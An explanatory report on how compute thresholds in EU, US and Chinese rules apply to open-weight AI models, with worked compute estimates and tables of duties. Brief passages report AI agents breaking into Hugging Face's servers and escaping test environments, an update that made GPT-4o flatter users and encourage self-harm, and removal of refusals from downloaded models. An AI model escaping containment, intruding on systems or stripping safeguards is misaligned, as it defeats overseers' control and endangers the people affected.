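# Regulatory Thresholds for Open-Weight AI Models and How Developers Respond to Them

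## What are open-weight models and regulatory thresholds?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has put its weights online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough hardware can run or change the model. A regulatory threshold is a level, set in a law or rule, above which extra duties apply. For AI models, the threshold is most often an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

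Fixed regulatory thresholds are an awkward fit for open-weight models. Much product regulation relies on manufacturers being able to recall or repair a product later, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded. Developers also know a fixed threshold in advance, so they may train a smaller model to stay below it, or train the larger one and keep its weights private. It is not obvious that either choice makes anyone safer.

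Open models have also become much stronger. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (used here to mean weights). Within a day, it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, The Wire China reported. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

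### From hosted access to open source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. With hosted access, people use it through an app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. At the fifth level, the developer releases the weights for download, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the sixth, the developer also releases the training data and code, but under a licence that restricts use, as with BigScience's BLOOM. At the seventh, the developer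 releases everything with no restrictions.

Developers of most downloadable models withhold the training code and data, so these models are not open source, although people often call them that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore defines an open-weight model only by whether the public can download its parameters, and treats openness in general as a spectrum.

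Under the AI Act, a model is "open-source" if it has a free and open licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Its training data need not be public. The licence can therefore matter as much as whether the weights can be downloaded. Most people in the field do not count Meta's Llama models as open source because their licences carry restrictive conditions. Kimi K3 shows how loosely the term is used. Lv describes its licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, while the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page names a separate "Kimi K3 License".

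### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterward. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face, the company could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies on other people's machines.

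Hosting platforms can still delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy.

Safeguards are the next difficulty. Some of them sit outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and a person running the weights at home simply leaves the filters out. Others come from training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can undo that lesson, sometimes by accident: Tse and colleagues point to evidence that ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Modified versions are easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a word for models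 from which someone has stripped the refusals. (A search count like this presumably includes many variants of the same few models, so it is better evidence of availability than of scale.)

The developer also cannot see how people use an open-weight model on their own hardware. By contrast, when Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban and report the accounts because every request had passed through its own systems. Any rule that requires developers to monitor use or trace incidents depends on information that the publisher of open weights may not have.

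Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the misuse risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors. Kimi K3's weights, at roughly four bits each, take up at least 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. This barrier doesn't prevent misuse of smaller models, and it weakens as hardware gets cheaper.

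### Counting training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A training compute threshold applies to the total FLOP performed by all processors over the whole training run.

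Outsiders rarely have the processor logs. They can still estimate the total from two numbers that many developers publish, using what *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is approximately how many operations training performs per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

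Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked case because Meta published everything needed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

and Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the EU line. On Heim and Koessler's numbers it would occupy about 200,000 A100 processors for a week, if they could all run at full speed.

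Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process each token. Many recent open models are instead mixtures of experts. Much of the network in these models consists of blocks called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The idle parameters still take up memory but add almost nothing to the arithmetic, so N in the formula has to be the active parameter count.

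The saving is large, as the table shows by comparing Llama with two sparse open models, Trinity Large and the earlier Kimi K2. *UberWeb* gives the figures for Trinity Large, and Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives those for Kimi K2.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
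| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Trinity Large is about the same total size as Llama and was trained on slightly more text, yet its training took roughly one twenty-ninth of the compute. Using Kimi K2's total parameter count in the formula by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and would place the model well above the EU threshold when it is well below it. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. The estimate also covers only the main training run, and how much of the other work a developer must add is both a legal and a technical question.

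### What a threshold can measure and what it can trigger

Thresholds are a common device outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group convened by the state's governor produced, cites a US rule that frees businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain recordkeeping duties. The purpose is to put heavier obligations on the few who warrant them and leave everyone else alone. For AI models, lawmakers have several quantities to choose from:

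- Training compute, as in the AI Act's 10^25 operations or the 10^26 of the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked. Developers can estimate it before training starts.
- Capability, meaning what the model can do in tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI this way, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A line of this sort moves as the field moves.
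- Revenue or spending, which describe the company and not the model. Under California's law a "large frontier developer" is one with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out.
- Number of users, which tracks how many people a failure could affect.
- Degree of openness. This one can cut either way: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records proposals to hold some open-weight models to stricter testing before release, and also proposals to exempt them from reporting.

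Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests would track risk better than compute does, but they object that nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before launch. For open-weight models, user counts hardly work even after launch, because a download may serve one person or a million. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the California working group thought training compute was possibly the most attractive option and cautioned that company-level thresholds, such as headcount, may miss important developers. A small firm can release a very capable model.

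Regulators decide separately what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The lightest requirement is reporting, in which the developer tells a regulator that the model exists and how its weights are protected. Stricter rules can require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities (an evaluation) or have an outside body check the developer's work (an audit). The strictest rules bar release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing a model only if it meets concrete, testable safety criteria.

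Developers can meet reporting and evaluation requirements and still publish the weights, though these requirements take time and money. A ban on releasing an open model must come before publication to have any effect. Heim and Koessler would not let compute alone decide whether to impose such a heavy restriction. They want the compute threshold to act as an initial filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention and obliges the developer to look for risks. The findings would then determine what precautions the developer must take. Tse and colleagues add that the capability levels that trigger precautions should be more conservative for open weights, because a closed developer can reduce some of the risk after launch with filters and access controls.

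### Two worries about a fixed line

A developer planning a model slightly above the threshold might shorten the training run to finish just below it, avoiding the duties with a model that is not meaningfully safer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, repeats Pistillo and Villalobos's list of four ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of earlier models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. The paper finds that the last option is open to developers because no existing regime attaches a duty to compute used to run a model.

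Heim and Koessler think this worry is easy to overstate. With a given architecture and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and therefore less dangerous model, so a developer that trims compute to stay under the threshold has done roughly what the regulator wanted. The disagreement is about whether the method really stays fixed. If developers can recover the lost capability by other means, the threshold changes how they build models but does little for safety. The table above shows that compute varies enormously between models of similar total size, but this doesn't settle the question, because developers have good reason to build sparse models even without a threshold, since these are cheaper to train and run.

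The opposite worry is that a threshold will discourage open releases that benefit the public. A developer may earn little directly from giving its weights away, so extra duties could lead it to sell access to a closed model instead, or to release a weaker open one. Open weights let hospitals and others with sensitive data run a model on their own premises, researchers study its internals, and smaller language communities adapt it without waiting for a large company to take an interest. They can also help defend against cyberattacks. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the safeguards on advanced closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack.

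That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter in which they accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have a commercial interest, since several signatories sell the chips or cloud services on which open models run, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

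## What changes for an open model above the EU threshold?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip much of the paperwork required of other developers. This exemption ends once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has the same duties as a company selling access to a closed model. It must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A developer can do most of this before releasing the weights. The rest requires control over the model that the developer loses on release, and the Act has no separate rules for that case.

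### Two lines, at 10^23 and 10^25

The duties apply to providers of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many distinct tasks and fit into many systems. That definition contains no number, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, supplied one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission picked the figure to match a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. (With the formula 6 × N × D, a billion parameters reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.)

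The figure is a rule of thumb. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller model with unusually broad abilities could fall inside. The guidelines don't bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act covers models placed on the EU market, whether paid or free. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, for example by uploading the weights to a public repository. The developer is then the provider, wherever it is based, and the site that hosts the files is not.

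The higher threshold is for models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is above this threshold and Kimi K2 is below it. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would exceed it after roughly 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2.

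The Commission can also designate individual models below the 10^25 threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including parameter count, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have high reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits hosted services, but someone who downloads weights need not register with the developer, so the Commission would probably have to justify designating an open-weight model by its capabilities.

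A developer still benefits from staying below the threshold. Above it, the extra duties apply automatically, while a provider designated below it owes them only once the Commission has informed it of the decision. The designated provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Under Recital 111, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds could take account of how a developer places a model on the market, which seems to allow a different threshold for open-weight models. The Commission has not set one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the existing threshold unchanged, although the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI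 Act* page described it in May as under review. The Commission also doesn't appear to have replaced the 2025 guidelines with a revised version. A developer planning a training run for 2027 therefore can't be sure that today's threshold will still apply when the model is released.

### Notifying the Commission and disputing the label

The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider whose model meets the condition to notify the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks start when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can be long before it does. Developers budget their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts (the long first phase, in which a model learns from bulk data). They should notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25, and otherwise keep tracking the model's compute.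 The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

Early notice matters more for open models because, according to Recital 112, measures to bring a model into compliance may be harder to carry out after it has been released as open source. If a developer gives notice before training, the AI Office has months to ask questions while the weights are still private. Article 52 does not, however, require the developer to wait for approval before publishing.

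The provider may argue, with its notice, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, which the provider must prove with actual or forecast benchmark results. This argument might work for older and cheaper open models, because they are compared with the best models of the day. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute, but it dates from 2024 and the best models have improved a lot since then. However, the European Commission intends to consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so exceeding it by a lot would count against the provider.

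Adding safeguards will not persuade the Commission to declassify a model, because they count only toward the later duty to reduce risk. This position is reasonable for open-weight models, since others can easily remove a model's refusals.

A provider that contests its model's systemic-risk classification must still meet the duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. A developer that published the weights in the meantime without doing the risk assessment would be in breach, and it would be too late to use the assessment to decide whether to publish. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only on the day the provider is told, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

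Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the Commission has not publicly confirmed the notification or designation of any open-weight model. This is weak evidence that no developer has notified the Commission of one, since developers can do so without announcing it.

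### What an open developer owes

The table sets out the duties in Articles 52 to 55. It separates models that qualify as open source under the Act from downloadable models whose licence or business terms do not qualify. The columns for models below the threshold assume that the Commission has not designated them.

| Duty | Open-source model, below 10^25 | Other open-weight model, below 10^25 | Any model above 10^25 |
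| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | Owed | Owed |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Waived | Owed | Owed |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Waived | Owed | Owed |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law | Owed | Owed | Owed |
| Public summary of training content | Owed | Owed | Owed |
| Notice to the Commission | None | None | Owed |
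| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | None | None | Owed |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk | None | None | Owed |
| Reporting of serious incidents | None | None | Owed |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | None | None | Owed |

The Act waives documentation duties for open models because its drafters saw less need for separate documentation when anyone can inspect the published weights and architecture. Weights reveal little about the training text or how the developer handled copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects remain. The European Commission's *Article 53* text withdraws the documentation waivers from every model with systemic risk, and Article 54 withdraws the waiver for appointing a representative.

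The four safety duties at the bottom of the table come from Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. Adversarial testing means trying to make the model do harm in order to find weaknesses before someone else does. All four duties apply to the whole model as soon as it crosses the threshold, and they do not phase in as compute increases. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 is therefore subject to the same duties as one at 10^26, though the Commission wants the measures to be proportionate to the risk.

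### Licences and business models that lose the exemption

To qualify as open source, a licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the developer loses all three waivers. The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- use only for research or other non-commercial purposes;
- a ban on passing on the model or its components;
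- a separate licence for users above a certain scale;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Meta's Llama licences don't meet the condition on scale because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. A developer may still require users to give credit or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. It may check downloaders' identities too, as long as the checks don't discriminate, for example by country of origin.

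Along with the weights, the developer must also publish enough information for others to use the model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and what they need to build it into a system.

A model with a qualifying licence can still miss the EU's open-source exemption if its developer monetises it. The European Commission counts it as monetisation if a developer charges for commercial use while leaving academic use free, requires users to buy support before they can get the model, or offers the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. Optional paid services don't count, so a company can let anyone download the weights from Hugging Face while selling hosted access to the same model. Several open developers earn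 money this way.

The Act waives no obligations for a permissively licensed model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It therefore gives developers a legal reason to choose a fully open licence over a restrictive one only below that threshold. The models above it matter most to safety, and their developers would have to choose a fully open licence for other reasons, such as winning users.

### Leaving the EU out of the licence

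A developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model off the European market. Under the guidelines, if a developer first supplies a model outside the EU to another company, which then builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe, the original developer is normally the model's provider under the Act. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' systems, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

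A company that builds on a model whose licence excludes the EU may inherit duties it is unable to perform. Suppose a small Belgian firm builds a medical assistant on such a model, trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks and summarise training data it has never seen. The firm would probably choose another model. Anyone in Europe willing to ignore the licence can still download the weights, so the exclusion would probably deny access to law-abiding European firms without stopping people intent on misuse.

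It is also unclear how explicit an exclusion must be. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU, but let European end users use products that contain the model. Since the guidelines require an exclusion to cover such products, terms like these may not be enough. The guidelines do not say whether a licence clause is sufficient if people in the EU can still download the model, or whether the developer must block European IP addresses. Until the Commission or a court decides a case, a developer that relies on the clause alone takes a risk.

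### Does the Code of Practice fit published weights?

Article 55 states each duty in a sentence or two. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer may lawfully refuse to sign, but it must then show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office. If a signatory later breaks the rules, the Commission may treat its commitments as a reason to lower the fine.

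Much of the chapter concerns work done before release. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies the risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. An open developer can do all of this, though a small laboratory may find it harder to get outside evaluators. The Commission has acknowledged that the market for these evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent.

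Mitigation is more demanding. The chapter requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including attacks by fine-tuning, and tells signatories to take their release strategy into account. An open developer can't block a suspicious fine-tuning job as a closed developer can, so its safety case has to rest on what the model cannot do even after someone has modified it. A developer could strengthen that case by removing dangerous material from the training data, and test it by fine-tuning a copy for harm and measuring the result. The Code also mentions withholding the weights at first and offering limited hosted access, which an open developer can do only before publishing them.

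Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model will rarely take on the original developer's obligations. A modifier usually becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training compute, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third mark will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so its own risk assessment would need to cover versions of the model with the refusals removed.

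The chapter's cybersecurity commitment does make allowance for open weights. It is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, and it stops applying to a model once its developer releases the weights publicly. Until then, the developer must protect them like any other company. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download. A strong open release can therefore relax the security requirements on weaker closed models. That makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

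The EU's rules fit open models worst after release. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described monitoring a model on the market as an obligation of the Act. The Code suggests some methods that need no access to users' computers, such as following public forums and software repositories or collecting feedback. A developer that also hosts its open model can study traffic on its own service, but not what people do with downloaded copies. Incident reporting has the same weakness, because the developer can report only what it learns and often depends on someone else to tell it.

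Correcting a problem is harder still. If a released model's risk turns out to be unacceptable, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. For published weights, this means removing the download page, changing the terms for new users and offering a better version. A developer could probably satisfy the chapter by doing this promptly, since nobody can lawfully be required to do the impossible, but the risk would remain. On the strictest reading of the Act, a developer should not publish a model if it could control the risks only with continuing access. The AI Office has not publicly endorsed or rejected that reading.

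### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require mitigation or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could exceed a small open laboratory's yearly income. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, so it seems unlikely to impose a fine that large for a minor lapse. It is unclear how it would collect a fine from a foreign developer with no European office or revenue.

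Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not require them to retrain these models where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but developers must disclose and justify what they leave undone.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the requests on 26 August. Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Virkkunen in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną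 inteligencją*, about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at over 30, but Virkkunen's numbers fit Borak's total better.

Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients but did not name them or say which questions they received. Many leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so some open developers probably received a request, and the training-data questions would apply to them even for models below 10^25. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have at least a provisional idea of which models are in that class, even without a public list.

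On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about incidents in which their agents escaped test environments. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Both companies run their models on infrastructure they control. If they cannot give the regulator a full account, a developer whose open model runs on thousands of other people's machines has little chance of doing so.

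The AI Office was still analysing the first round of replies in November, and Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible. As of early December, no fine against an open-weight developer is publicly known. How soon that changes may depend on staffing. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it does, the developer of an open model slightly above 10^25 and well behind the frontier may owe every duty in the table but go a long time before anyone checks its compliance.

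## How do US and Chinese rules treat open weights?

No US law in force stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. California requires disclosures from developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Both states apply their stricter requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most open-weight developers have few or no obligations under these laws. Bills pending in Congress use the same compute threshold. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that could apply to publishing weights, but it also promised to treat open-source releases leniently.

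### Three US thresholds that no longer apply

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold to US policy. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company training a model above the relevant threshold had to tell the federal government about the training run, who held the weights, how it protected them and the results of its safety tests. Open-weight developers had to file the same reports as closed ones, and publishing the weights added no further requirements.

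The order separately told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to keep collecting evidence on their risks so that it could act if needed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which also ended the reporting duty.

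Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had published an export rule that created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. (An Export Control Classification Number tells exporters which restrictions apply to a product.) Sending those weights abroad would usually have required a licence, but the category excluded published weights, so an open release would have needed none. The rule also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a strong open release would have exempted other companies' weaker closed models. The EU Code's security commitment rests on the same reasoning.

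Under the rule, a company that failed to get a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer could still have lawfully posted them online for everyone. The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone furthest. It covered a model only if the training took more than 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the time, the two tests gave similar results. Suppose a developer rents NVIDIA H100 processors, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run then takes

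10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 processor-seconds ≈ 69 million processor-hours

and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same run costs about $70 million, and an identical model would have escaped the bill. A combined test of this kind loosens as hardware gets cheaper, even if the compute figure stays put.

Before publishing the weights of a covered model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. The assessment also had to cover modified versions that other people might make. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. This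 was the most demanding requirement for developers of open-weight models, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. The bill also required developers to be able to completely shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not copies held by others.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

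### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 figure and replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer".

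All frontier developers must publish a short report when they deploy a new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments of each new model. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

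SB 53 neither exempts open weights nor imposes special duties on them. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so posting the weights counts as deployment. Its cybersecurity provision covers only unreleased weights. Since the law doesn't require official approval, a developer can publish its report and its weights on the same day.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, the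 provision most likely to have kept an open model from being released.

With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its frontier-AI safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast. An annual audit suits a company that keeps running and updating its models, but for an open release it may come months after people have downloaded the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, which resembles the other two. Its definitions may still differ, so a developer close to a threshold would need to check them separately.

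### Which open developers fall outside

Most open-weight models used too little training compute to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that amount, and Kimi K2 used about 3%. Kimi K3 would reach the threshold only after roughly 160 trillion training tokens, about ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2. Unless Moonshot did an extraordinary amount of further training, K3 is below the threshold. California therefore probably requires nothing from Moonshot for K3, not even the short report.

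The revenue test exempts some of the remaining developers from the heavier duties. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory inside a large group isn't exempt. Alibaba and Meta each have far more than $500 million in revenue, so either would owe the heavier duties if it published a model above 10^26 operations. A start-up with the same model and $200 million in revenue, which may well be an open-weight developer, would owe only the short report and incident notices. The public's exposure to the model doesn't depend on who trained it, so the revenue test makes more sense as a way of sparing small companies than as a measure of risk.

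Most downstream developers also fall outside the rules. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model with modest compute stays far below 10^26 operations, unless the original developer's compute counts towards the total. The California wording is ambiguous on whether it does.

Nothing in SB 53 exempts foreign companies. California would still have trouble collecting a penalty from a laboratory in Beijing with no US office.

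### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

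The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. (It prints the figure as "10✖26", which read literally is 260.) Above that threshold, it sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

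The spending test changes the result for companies that earn little from their models, as illustrated by these hypothetical cases. Each company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| $100 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
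| $600 million | $2 billion | Large | Large |
| $3 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |

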